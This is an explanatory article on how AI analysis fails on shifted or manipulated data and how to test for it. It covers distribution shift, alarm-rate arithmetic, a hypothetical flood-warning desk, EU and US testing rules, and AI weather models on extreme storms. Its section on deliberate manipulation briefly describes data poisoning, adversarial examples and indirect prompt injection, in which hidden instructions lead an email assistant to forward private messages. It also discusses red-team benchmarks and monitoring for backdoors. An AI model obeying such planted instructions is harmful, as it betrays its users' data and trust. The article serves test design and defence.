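# How AI Analysis Fails on Unfamiliar and Manipulated Data, and How to Test for It

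## Why AI analysis fails on unfamiliar or altered data

AI systems that forecast floods, read medical scans, filter spam or summarise documents learn patterns from past data and apply them to new data. This works while the new data resemble the old. It can fail when conditions change, when a situation arises that nobody planned for, or when someone tampers with the data. Testing for these failures draws on statistics, safety engineering and computer security.

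*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides AI systems into predictive and generative ones. A predictive system outputs a number, a class or a probability, such as a flood forecast or a diagnosis. A generative system, such as a chatbot that writes a briefing, produces text, images or actions.

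### From collection to output

To build a predictive system that looks for blood clots in lung scans, developers collect old scans, and radiologists label each one as showing a clot or not. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. In use, a scanner produces a new image, software converts it to the right format, the model outputs the probability of a clot, and the system raises an alarm if that probability exceeds a threshold. AI weather models work in much the same way, training on decades of past observations to forecast tomorrow's weather.

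The data can change at any of these points while the model stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, lists cameras that start to blur, sensor mountings that wear and vibrate, and a temperature module that uses Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit.

A generative system takes in data at several stages. Developers first train a language model on vast amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and then train it further for particular tasks. When a user asks a research assistant a question, the software typically searches a document store or the web and adds what it finds to the prompt, alongside the question and the developer's instructions. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. An agent also uses the model's output to call tools, such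 as a web browser, and feeds the results into the next prompt. Outside material therefore keeps entering the system long after the model was tested, in the same stream of text as the instructions.

### What a test score assumes

Before releasing a model, developers normally test it on labelled examples kept out of training and count how many it gets wrong. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that an error rate measured on n examples has a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/n), so about 10,000 examples are enough to estimate the true error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

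"True" here means true of the population that supplied the test examples. Often the training and test examples come from the same collection, shuffled and split in two. The standard theory assumes that both come from one distribution, meaning one set of possible cases with fixed frequencies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likens this assumption to a contract that deployment often breaks. Hodge and colleagues describe a wider version, the "closed-world assumption", under which data encountered in deployment also come from that distribution.

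When test data don't resemble deployment data, a bigger test does not help. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) expresses the problem as R_D(f) − R_B(f), where R_D(f) is the average error of model f in deployment and R_B(f) is its average error on a benchmark, a standard test that many developers share. More test examples reduce the uncertainty about R_B(f) but do not change the gap. With a million examples, the benchmark error rate would be precise to a tenth of a percentage point, but it could still differ from the deployment error rate by twenty points.

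The same paper splits the gap into contributions from separate assumptions. For a medical chatbot, one assumption might be that patients describe their symptoms as clearly as an exam question does. The split is approximate because the size of each contribution depends on the order in which one drops the assumptions. Testers can use it to rank the assumptions and check the most consequential ones first.

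*Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The startup had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students for comparison. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or drinking habits, without detecting the disease. It would have scored just as well on held-back samples from the same two groups, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

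In less extreme cases, the drop in performance varies considerably. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, found much lower scores on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. But it selected datasets for their large drops and excluded others where a real shift did little damage, so it is poor evidence of how often shifts hurt performance.

Small differences in the data can matter as well. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a case in which researchers collected new test images for an established benchmark and models scored lower on them. The researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had collected the new images. Another possible cause was over-tuning, since developers had for years chosen models by their scores on the old images. But over-tuning should have hurt newer models at least as much as older ones, and the newer models'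 scores fell less.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" in general-purpose generative systems, which perform better in controlled tests than in real conditions. Adding irrelevant information to a maths problem can significantly lower their accuracy. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture but 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture. Newer models have since come out, so those percentages have probably changed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which followed a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 participants, reports that it is still difficult to apply test results to real-world settings and to predict worst-case risks. Ni and Goyal's *Shift Happens* describes similar failures in models that combine text and images, where one of the inputs may also be missing.

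*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) concludes that the conditions of use are part of an accuracy claim. "95% accurate" is incomplete without the people, places and conditions it applies to.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between a system's training data and the data it meets in use. To describe one precisely, let x be the input and y the correct answer. P(x) is how often each input occurs, P(y) is how often each answer occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of an answer given the input. As *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets out, the joint distribution factors in two ways:

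P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

Each kind of shift changes one factor and leaves its partner alone.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same, but the brightness and contrast fall in a range that the training images barely covered.

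In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. Flu causes much the same symptoms in July as in January, but far fewer people have it in July.

In concept shift, also called concept drift, P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of soft drink names in the United States, where the same drink is called "soda" in one region and "pop" in another, so the correct label in one region is wrong in the other.

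The definitions separate these shifts, but in practice several things usually change at once. The definitions can also mislead, because label shift changes P(y|x) too. By Bayes' rule, a cough becomes weaker evidence of flu when flu becomes rarer. But label shift normally changes the mix of inputs as well (here, fewer coughs), which a monitoring system can detect. Pure concept shift leaves the inputs unchanged. In the textbook's extreme case, every "cat" becomes a "dog" overnight while the pictures stay the same. Only fresh labels could reveal that change, however many unlabelled pictures were collected.

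Covariate shift is easier to correct statistically, but only when the unfamiliar kind of data is rare in the training set rather than absent. If night scenes made up 5% of the training images and make up 50% of the images in use, developers can give each night image ten times its original weight and retrain. The weight is the frequency in use divided by the frequency in training. If the training set held no night images, there is nothing to reweight.

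### The alarm calculation

Label shift can make a detector unreliable even if the detector has not changed. Sensitivity and specificity describe a detector's quality. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Suppose both are 90%, and 1,000 people take the test.

| | 20% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
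| People with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms (90% of them) | 180 | 18 |
| People without the condition | 800 | 980 |
| False alarms (10% of them) | 80 | 98 |
| All alarms | 260 | 116 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 69% | 16% |

In general, with sensitivity s, specificity c and prevalence π (the share of people who have the condition), the share of alarms that are correct is sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)). Overall accuracy does not reveal the drop in this share, because it is 90% in both columns. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate in the right-hand column.

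This happens with approved medical products. In *ESR Essentials*, a guide for European radiologists, Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) give the example of a tool that finds unsuspected clots in the lungs. It is cleared for sale in Europe and the United States and has 94% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In a hospital where 3% of patients have such clots, 63% of its alarms are false. Studies for regulatory approval commonly use groups in which about half the patients have the disease, because that keeps the studies small. In such a group, by the formula above, about 5% of the tool's alarms would be false.

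*Routine Laboratory-Based Machine Learning for Discriminating Multiple Myeloma from Clinical Mimickers* projects a similar fall for a blood-cancer model. The share of its alarms that are correct would drop from 93% in the study group, where 48% of patients had the disease, to 43% if 5% of patients had it and 13% if 1% did.

Such projections rely on the label-shift assumption that sensitivity and specificity stay constant, which can be badly wrong. In *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network*, the same detector for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, found 58.3% of cases in one dataset and 99.2% in another, while its specificity fell from 99.3% to 89.7%. Putting a vendor's sensitivity and a local prevalence into the formula therefore gives a first estimate at best. Klontzas and colleagues recommend that hospitals check a tool on their own patients and scanning protocols before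 relying on it.

### Shift, edge cases and deliberate manipulation

Distribution shift concerns the general run of the data. An edge case is a rare situation or combination of conditions that design and testing did not cover, such as a robotaxi's encounter with a stopped school bus. Hodge and colleagues offer a traffic sign so uncommon that only a few training images show it. The sign belongs to the world in which the car is supposed to drive, and the model may still not have learned it. (A Chinese sign in front of a car built for Europe is another matter, because the car was never meant to drive there.)

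Failures on edge cases barely change the average error rate. If a situation makes up one in 100,000 inputs and the system fails on it every time, the overall error rate rises by 0.001 percentage points. Whether that is tolerable depends on the consequences of the failure, which the average doesn't measure.

People can also shift the data by reacting to the system. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a hypothetical lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and trainers with default. Once applicants learn this, they all wear Oxfords without becoming more creditworthy. They need no technical skill to do this and may mean no harm.

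An attacker goes looking for the failure. The three main routes follow the path of the data:

- Data poisoning means planting false or malicious data where a system will train on it, retrieve it or store it, for instance by publishing documents that developers later sweep into a training set.
- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model misreads it. Vassilev and colleagues cite stop signs that vision models classified as speed limit signs.
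- Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in a page, email or file, and a language model follows them while processing it. According to the NIST guide, attackers can use this to corrupt a summary, suppress a source or have an email assistant forward private messages.

Natural changes in data, such as fog or new slang, occur regardless of where a model is weak, so for such changes the frequency of failure is a sensible thing to measure. An attacker, however, can search for the weak points. Suppose a spam filter wrongly passes one junk message in a thousand. It performs well against senders who ignore it. But a sender who can test messages against the filter will try variants until one gets through, then send that one to everybody. The error rate on this sender's messages is then close to 100%, even though the filter has not changed.

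The two situations call for different quantities. If ℓ is the loss, a number for how bad an output is, then

average error = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

worst-case error = E[max over allowed δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y)]

where E is the average over the inputs in use and δ is a change that the attacker makes to an input. The worst-case formula takes the most damaging permitted change to each input before averaging. Everything hangs on "allowed": a few altered pixels make one test, a sticker on a road sign makes another, and a result for the pixels does not carry over to the sticker.

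Vassilev and colleagues treat accuracy as average-case performance and robustness as worst-case performance, and they report that the two often conflict. Systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to be easier to attack, and making a system more robust can reduce its accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues also note that an adversarial example may come from the same distribution as the training data. A filter that screens out unfamiliar inputs would let such an example through.

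### Real-world testing and red-teaming

Real-world testing puts a system into its intended setting, with ordinary users and live data, and measures how often it fails and with what consequences. It also covers the people who use the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which a model's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how well people performed with it. In red-teaming, people or programs act as attackers and try to make the system fail. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but the share of attacks that succeed does not estimate how often ordinary users will encounter a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries.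 The paper argues that finding no failures on such prompts provides no evidence about deployment unless the tester adds an assumption that links the two. It acknowledges that the prompts might be unlike everyday queries but close to what real attackers send. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attack traffic, and the paper reports no known collection of this kind.

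## Setting the scope of the tests

A test result holds only for the conditions and attackers the testers chose. Before running any tests, they should therefore write down where and when the system is meant to work, how data reach it, who might attack it, which failures matter most, and what counts as a pass.

Consider an invented flood-warning desk at a regional public agency, covering 12 districts along one river. A predictive model reads 40 river gauges every 15 minutes, along with satellite images, and outputs the probability that each district will flood within 24 hours. A language model reads local reports, such as council notices, news pages and residents' messages, and drafts a briefing that combines them with the forecast. A duty officer reads the briefing and decides whether to warn the public. The desk's five decisions might look like this:

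| Decision | Predictive model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Air temperature above freezing; at least 34 gauges reporting, with readings under 30 minutes old. Otherwise, fixed water-level rules take over | Reports in the region's two main languages, under six hours old. Otherwise, the briefing gives the forecast alone |
| Weak points in the data flow | A gauge clogs or repeats an old reading; satellite images arrive late | Anyone can post a report; news of an old flood resurfaces as new |
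| Threat model | An intruder with a stolen maintenance password lowers the readings | A hoaxer with no login publishes false reports or hidden instructions |
| Worst failure | No alarm before a flood | The briefing omits a true report of flooding |
| Pass mark (only the agency's safety director may waive it) | Detects 90% of floods overall and 80% in every district, with at most three false alarms per correct one | Names no flooded place without a genuine report; follows no planted instruction in the agreed set of attacks |

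### Operating conditions

A system's operating conditions are the places, times, inputs and uses its owners intend it for. The training data are a good place to start when defining them. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report on testing AI for the US Air Force, gives the example of a model that will be inaccurate in below-freezing weather because it has no training data from such weather. The flood desk's archive covers only mild winters, and ice can dam a river and raise the water without any rain, so the desk excludes freezing weather from the operating conditions.

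Somebody must be able to check each condition while the system runs. The National Academies warn that models cannot reliably recognise data unlike their training data. The desk therefore sets limits on things ordinary software can check, such as the temperature and the number of working gauges, rather than using a vague condition like "normal rainfall patterns".

The flood desk also needs a plan for when the conditions fail. If the model simply stopped, it would raise no alarms, and the duty officer could mistake that for a calm river. A separate program therefore alerts the officer and switches to fixed water-level rules.

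Owners can make a system look better by narrowing its operating conditions. Suppose the desk's conditions hold for 95% of hours, but storms knock out gauges, so 40% of floods happen in the other 5%. A model that detects 90% of floods within its conditions detects 0.6 × 90% = 54% of all floods. If the fallback water-level rules catch 70% of the floods outside those conditions, the desk detects 54% + 28% = 82% of all floods. Testers should count the floods outside the conditions, not just the hours, and test the fallback as well as the model.

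### The data-flow map

A data-flow map traces each input from its source to the final decision. At every step, testers mark whether data can go missing, become stale or change, and who or what could cause that.

In the flood desk's system, a gauge measures the water level, a radio link sends the reading to a database, and a script converts it to the model's units. Debris can block the gauge, and the link can fail. If the script fills the gap with the last known value, the river will appear steady even if it is rising. A contractor might also fit a new gauge that measures from a different zero point. The National Academies note that even an update to a sensor's software can shift the data.

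They define "AI corruption" to include both accidental and deliberate manipulation, so one map can cover both. A gauge that reads 40 centimetres too low produces the same forecast whether mud or an intruder caused the error. But mud usually affects only one gauge, so comparing it with its neighbours may reveal the error. An intruder could lower the readings of several neighbouring gauges together so that they still agree.

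A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker could enter it, affect it or extract data from it. The National Academies extend this to the physical surroundings, because an attacker can mislead a sensor without touching a computer. The attack surface should also include the training archive and the test data. Someone who alters the test data can keep an important scenario out of the tests, and someone who only reads the data can learn how to make the system fail.

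The map can also show when two inputs share a source. If a local news site copies its river levels from the agency's own web page, a faulty gauge will produce both a wrong forecast and a news story that seems to confirm it. Old briefings can also return as inputs when other websites republish them as "local reports".

### The threat model

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Vassilev and colleagues' guide for NIST (2025) classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It distinguishes four objectives:

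- Availability breakdown makes the system unusable or slow. Thousands of junk reports could delay the flood briefing.
- Integrity violation makes the outputs wrong, for instance through false gauge readings.
- Privacy compromise exposes confidential data, such as the addresses in residents' messages.
- Misuse enablement, which concerns generative systems, gets around the developers' restrictions. An attacker might use the briefing model to write fake evacuation orders.

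An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from "white-box", where the attacker has the model's internal numbers, to "black-box", where the attacker sees only its outputs. This knowledge is separate from access, which is the ability to change the model's inputs. The hoaxer at the flood desk knows little about the language model but can give it text. An engineer at the company that built the model might know everything about it and have no way to change its inputs.

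A usable threat model is specific enough to guide a test. The desk's might read: "An outsider who can publish web pages, but cannot log in to our systems, has read our past briefings and wants to cause a false warning for one district." The threat model should also list the attackers the tests leave out, such as a foreign state tampering with the satellite feed. It also helps determine how much access a red team receives.

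Published research can be a poor guide to which attackers are realistic. The National Academies found that existing studies assumed unimpeded access to the model, which the defences around an Air Force system would normally prevent. They recommend preparing both for an enemy who uses camouflage and concealment without breaking into the network and for one who breaks in first. They also warn that an attack developed on a model that is easy to access may work on a protected one.

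That assessment dates from 2023 and concerns military systems behind strong defences. The flood desk's language model takes public web pages as input, so the hoaxer can reach it without breaking in.

### Ranking the failures

Few teams can test everything, so they rank failures by harm and likelihood. A simple method is to multiply the two. Suppose the desk's staff estimate a 2% chance each year that a stuck gauge hides a flood, and score the harm at 1,000 points. They estimate a 30% chance each year that a hoax leads to a needless evacuation, and score that harm at 50 points. The expected harms are 20 and 15 points a year, so they test for the stuck gauge first.

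These estimates are rough. If the chance of a hidden flood could be from 0.5% to 8%, its expected harm ranges from 5 to 80 points, which is wide enough to reverse the ranking. The desk should therefore test any failure that could kill people, whatever its score.

The likelihood of an attack is especially hard to estimate because attackers search for weak points, so it makes more sense to ask how much effort and access each attack needs. A false report, for example, takes a few minutes to write. The National Academies add that ordinary security weaknesses, such as software flaws and insiders, often pose a greater threat than attacks specific to AI. Tests for attacks that use a stolen password should therefore come before tests for subtly altered satellite images.

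Until the desk has tested whether its duty officers notice false briefings, it has little basis for lowering a harm score because a person checks the output. The National Academies found that the effect of attacks on people working with AI was not well understood.

### Pass marks and waivers

A test's pass mark should depend on what the system will be used for. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is another name for sensitivity. Raising the alarm threshold usually improves precision but lowers recall. In the National Academies' example, a system that selects military targets may need high precision, while a surveillance system may need high recall. A flood desk, like the surveillance system, may need high recall.

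Costs can help set the threshold. Suppose a warning costs C, whether or not a flood follows, and prevents a loss of L if one does. Warning is worthwhile when the probability of a flood, p, satisfies pL > C, or p > C/L. If C is €100,000 and L is €1 million, the desk should warn above 10%. At a probability of 10%, nine out of ten warnings would be needless, and residents may start to ignore warnings. C should include that loss of trust. The rule also requires the model's probabilities to be calibrated, so that floods follow about 10% of its 10% forecasts, for example.

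Testers should decide what counts as passing before they see any results. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one but has a 5% chance of looking better on any single measure through luck. If the team compares the two on ten independent measures and reports only the best result, it has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of reporting an improvement that isn't real.

Because accuracy and robustness to attack often conflict, the same version of a system should have to pass tests of both. The National Academies also found that defences built against known attacks do not work against new ones, so the test attacks should include some that the developers have not seen.

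For some failures, such as backdoors, the pass mark needs to apply to a separate monitor instead of the model. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, and the National Academies consider it infeasible to test every possible trigger. They recommend that testers simulate a backdoor attack, make the model fail on purpose and check that the monitor detects the failure.

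Someone will eventually want to deploy a system that has narrowly failed its tests. The agency should decide in advance who may allow this, and that person should not be responsible for the project's deadline. At the flood desk, the safety director can grant a waiver but must give a written reason and an expiry date. Without a waiver, the desk keeps using its water-level rules.

### European Union rules

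The EU AI Act places most of its testing duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems with the uses listed in Annex III and certain safety-related AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. Annex III covers systems that dispatch emergency services, so a flood desk that decided where to send fire crews would probably qualify. It is less clear whether one that only drafts briefings would.

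The EU AI Act's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the accuracy levels and how the provider measured them. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, protections must cover data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

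As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet apply. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Legislators cited delays in writing technical standards and setting up national assessment bodies. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, such as the flood desk, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

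One of the missing standards is *prEN 18282*, a draft on AI cybersecurity from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It is meant to set objective criteria for judging whether a protective measure is adequate. The draft reached the public enquiry stage in May 2026, and publication is listed for 12 January 2027. The Digital Omnibus also lets high-risk systems satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting the conditions in the EU's separate cybersecurity law for digital products. These systems must still meet Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements.

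Article 60 of the EU AI Act permits, but does not require, trials in real conditions before a system goes on sale. It lies outside the postponed part of the Act and has applied since 2 August 2026. The provider must send the national authority a plan covering the trial's aims, methods, places, population, duration and monitoring. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires explicit permission. The provider must also register the trial.

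The Digital Omnibus extended Article 60 of the EU AI Act to products under Section A of Annex I, which lists laws to which the Act applies directly. For products under Section B, such as machinery, *Article 60a* lets each member state decide whether to allow trials under its own framework.

An Article 60 trial may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six after notifying the authority. A flood that occurs once in ten years on average has only about a 10% chance of happening during a 12-month trial, so a flood desk would also need tests on past or simulated floods.

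### United States federal rules

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo M-25-21, sets minimum practices for US federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, even if a person oversees those decisions. AI used in safety-critical functions of emergency services is presumed to be high-impact. A federal flood desk's AI would therefore probably qualify, unless an official explained in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why it did not.

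Before deployment, the agency must run tests that reflect "expected real-world outcomes" and prepare plans to reduce the risks. If it has no access to the model, code or data, it can query the service and observe the outputs, or give the vendor test data and get the results. The agency must also write an impact assessment. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment, and a named person signs to accept the risk. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

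Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, though agencies must still follow the practices where practicable. Only the officer may waive a practice for a particular system, and only after finding in writing that the practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must review the waiver every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary of it.

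How an agency classifies a system therefore matters a great deal. In August 2026 the federal personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category that needs extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

Vought's memo does not cover national security systems. The National Academies cite a January 2023 Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons. Under the directive, the department's operational testing director evaluates whether testing was rigorous and realistic, including "potential adversary action".

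Under the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, private developers of the most advanced models can choose whether to submit them for federal testing before release. Officials measure models' cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark. Developers of models above a threshold may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order creates no power to require a licence. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of a new federal process for advanced AI remained confidential.

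### What the rules leave to testers

Neither Article 15 nor M-25-21 sets a numerical pass mark. A provider that declares a flood detection rate of 70% meets Article 15's duty to declare accuracy, but someone must still judge whether 70% is "appropriate". M-25-21 requires agencies to have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that performs below an appropriate level, but doesn't specify that level. Its waiver rules cover only the required practices, so an agency that sets its own pass mark must also decide who may overrule it.

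Testers must also choose which changes in the data to simulate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) separates non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns distribution shift, from resistance to attack. Article 15 of the Act covers both in separate paragraphs but does not specify how far test conditions should depart from the training data. The flood desk's testers might therefore have to choose between simulating a storm as bad as the worst on record and one 20% worse.

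Testers also have to define the threat model themselves. Article 15 lists types of attack but does not specify the attacker's skill or access. It does not name indirect prompt injection, although its general duty to resist outsiders who try to alter a system's outputs probably covers it. M-25-21's paragraph on testing before deployment does not mention attackers, so an agency could follow it by testing the flood desk only on genuine reports, leaving the hoaxer's attack untested.

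## Testing predictive systems outside their training data

If the flood desk drew its test set at random from the same archive as the training data, the test would overstate how well the model predicts new floods. The draw could put the 14:00 and 14:30 readings from one flood in the training set and the 14:15 reading in the test set. The model could then score well by interpolating between the two training readings, which it can't do for a flood that hasn't happened yet.

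Testers can test a predictive system on unfamiliar data by holding out whole blocks of data from training, such as a year, a district or the worst storms. They then report results for the worst-performing subgroups alongside the average, compare the model with a simple or physics-based one, and choose a score that suits the type of forecast. Most of the evidence in this section comes from AI weather forecasting, which has decades of records, a strong physics-based model for comparison and, since 2026, an unresolved dispute about how to interpret the results.

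### Holding out periods, places and sources

The held-out block should match the change the testers are worried about. If the model will run next year, they train on the earlier years and test on the latest. If the agency plans to add a district, they hold out all the data from one existing district, and repeat this for each district in turn. If a contractor will install a new make of gauge, they hold out the data from one existing make. A gap of some days between the training and test data is sensible, so that no single flood appears in both.

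*Toward Foundation Models for Earth Monitoring* (2021) proposed splitting satellite data by country or date in this way, and noted that each split yields a different evaluation. *EarthShift* (2026), by Doerksen and Kerner of Arizona State University, extends the idea by pairing familiar and unfamiliar datasets for 11 tasks, covering changes in time, place, scale, sensor and data source. Eight models pre-trained on images of the Earth performed 15–20% worse on average on the unfamiliar data, regardless of their size, design or training method.

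In that test, general-purpose vision models, and even models trained only on labelled examples for the task, were about as robust as the specialised ones. No model was best on every kind of change. When the researchers retrained all of each model's internal numbers for the task, each of the top three models came first on only one or two kinds of change. An agency that expects to replace its sensors should therefore look at the results for new sensors rather than the overall ranking. The 15–20% figure depends on the datasets that Doerksen and Kerner chose, so it should not be used to discount performance elsewhere.

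Holding out blocks also shows how little evidence an archive contains. In one year the flood desk's 40 gauges produce 1.4 million readings but may record only three floods. Suppose the held-out years contain 20 floods and the model detects 18 of them. Its detection rate is 90%, exactly the desk's pass mark, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Narrowing that interval would require more floods, not more gauges.

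### Removing the strongest storms from training

The most direct way to find out whether a model can forecast something worse than anything in its training data is to remove the worst cases, retrain the model and test it on those cases. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, Nvidia's AI weather model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

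The training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Sun and colleagues removed every moment from 1979–2015 at which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Strong cyclones have low pressure at their centres, so this removed roughly every cyclone of Category 3 to 5. It also removed a quarter of the data, which could have harmed the model by itself, so they made a control set of the same size by removing other moments at random and keeping all the strong storms. Two more sets lacked strong cyclones only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. They trained five models, each from different random starting values, on each of these four sets and on the complete data.

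Sun and colleagues tested the 25 models on 20 storms from 2018–2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the models trained on complete or randomly thinned data went below 970 hPa. The five-day forecasts from the models trained without strong storms never went below 980 hPa. When started from an already intense storm, these models forecast that it would weaken. A warning service relying on these forecasts would have expected a moderate storm and had no sign that anything was wrong.

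The usual scores did not reveal the problem either. All three groups of models had similar errors for global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones, and forecast the paths of the strong storms about equally well.

The models trained without strong storms from one ocean did better. They forecast that every tested storm in that ocean would intensify, and for three of the 13 western Pacific storms they did about as well as models trained on the complete data. Strong tropical cyclones in other oceans had evidently helped. Storms outside the tropics had not helped, although many reached equally low pressures, because different physical processes drive them. To judge whether an event is unfamiliar, a tester should therefore look for physically similar events anywhere in the training data, rather than only check whether one variable has left its usual local range.

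Sun and colleagues tested one model on one kind of extreme weather. They expect other AI weather models to share the weakness because those models learn in a similar way, but they call this speculation. Hassanzadeh was firmer, saying in Smart Cities Dive's *Can AI accurately predict weather?* (2026) that a model is unlikely to reliably predict a kind of event it has never seen.

Few buyers can repeat this experiment, since each model took about a week to train on four high-end chips. One alternative is to generate the missing storms. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. An algorithm repeatedly adjusted these changes until the storm turned west in a weather model's simulation, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012 before striking the US East Coast. The altered Fiona had a central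 pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Because such a storm never occurred, there is no true outcome to score a forecast against, but it can still be used to compare two forecasting models or rehearse an emergency plan.

### Record-breaking weather and a physics-based rival

Testers can also wait for nature to supply the extremes. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected cases from 2020 in which the weather broke a local record. They divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into cells a quarter of a degree wide. For each cell and calendar month they found the highest temperature in 1979–2017, the period that had supplied the training data for nearly all the AI models. Anything hotter in 2020 counted as a record. This produced 162,751 heat records, along with 32,991 for cold and 53,345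 for wind. (They are not 162,751 separate events, because one heatwave breaks records in many neighbouring cells.)

Zhang and colleagues compared the AI models with HRES, a single high-resolution forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that calculates the weather from physical equations. Without this comparison, larger errors on record days would show only that records are hard to forecast. The researchers measured the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Over the whole of 2020, the AI models GraphCast and Fuxi had lower errors than HRES on temperature at most lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes). Those two and a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, also had lower errors than HRES on wind.

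On record-breaking weather, HRES beat all three AI models at nearly every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The AI models forecast too few records and made them too mild. Their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. The pattern was the same in 2018. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data, whereas physical equations have no such cap.

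Evaluating forecasts only on days when a record occurred creates a problem that statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Someone who forecast a record every day would do very well on those days but be useless the rest of the year. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted false alarms over the whole year and, in a separate check, chose the days by what the models had forecast instead of by what happened. HRES performed best both times.

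### Why a forecast of the mean mutes extremes

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that Zhang and colleagues compared two different kinds of forecast. Developers trained the AI models to minimise squared error, and the forecast that minimises expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes. HRES instead calculates one physically possible course of the weather. Zhang and colleagues had themselves noted that these AI models predict a mean and smooth out sharp peaks.

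In a hypothetical town with a record high of 38°C, the temperature reaches 41°C on 20 of 100 days with a similar weather pattern and 33°C on the other 80. A run of a physics-based model correctly predicts 80% of the hot days and 80% of the ordinary days, so it predicts 41°C on 32 days, of which 16 turn out hot and 16 ordinary.

Suppose an AI model has learned these frequencies perfectly and outputs the mean. When the physics run shows 41°C, the chance of a hot day is one half, so the AI model forecasts 37°C. When the run shows 33°C, four of the 68 days turn out hot, so the AI model forecasts about 33.5°C.

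| RMSE | All 100 days | The 20 record days |
|---|---|---|
| Physics run | 3.6°C | 3.6°C |
| Mean forecast | 2.7°C | 4.9°C |

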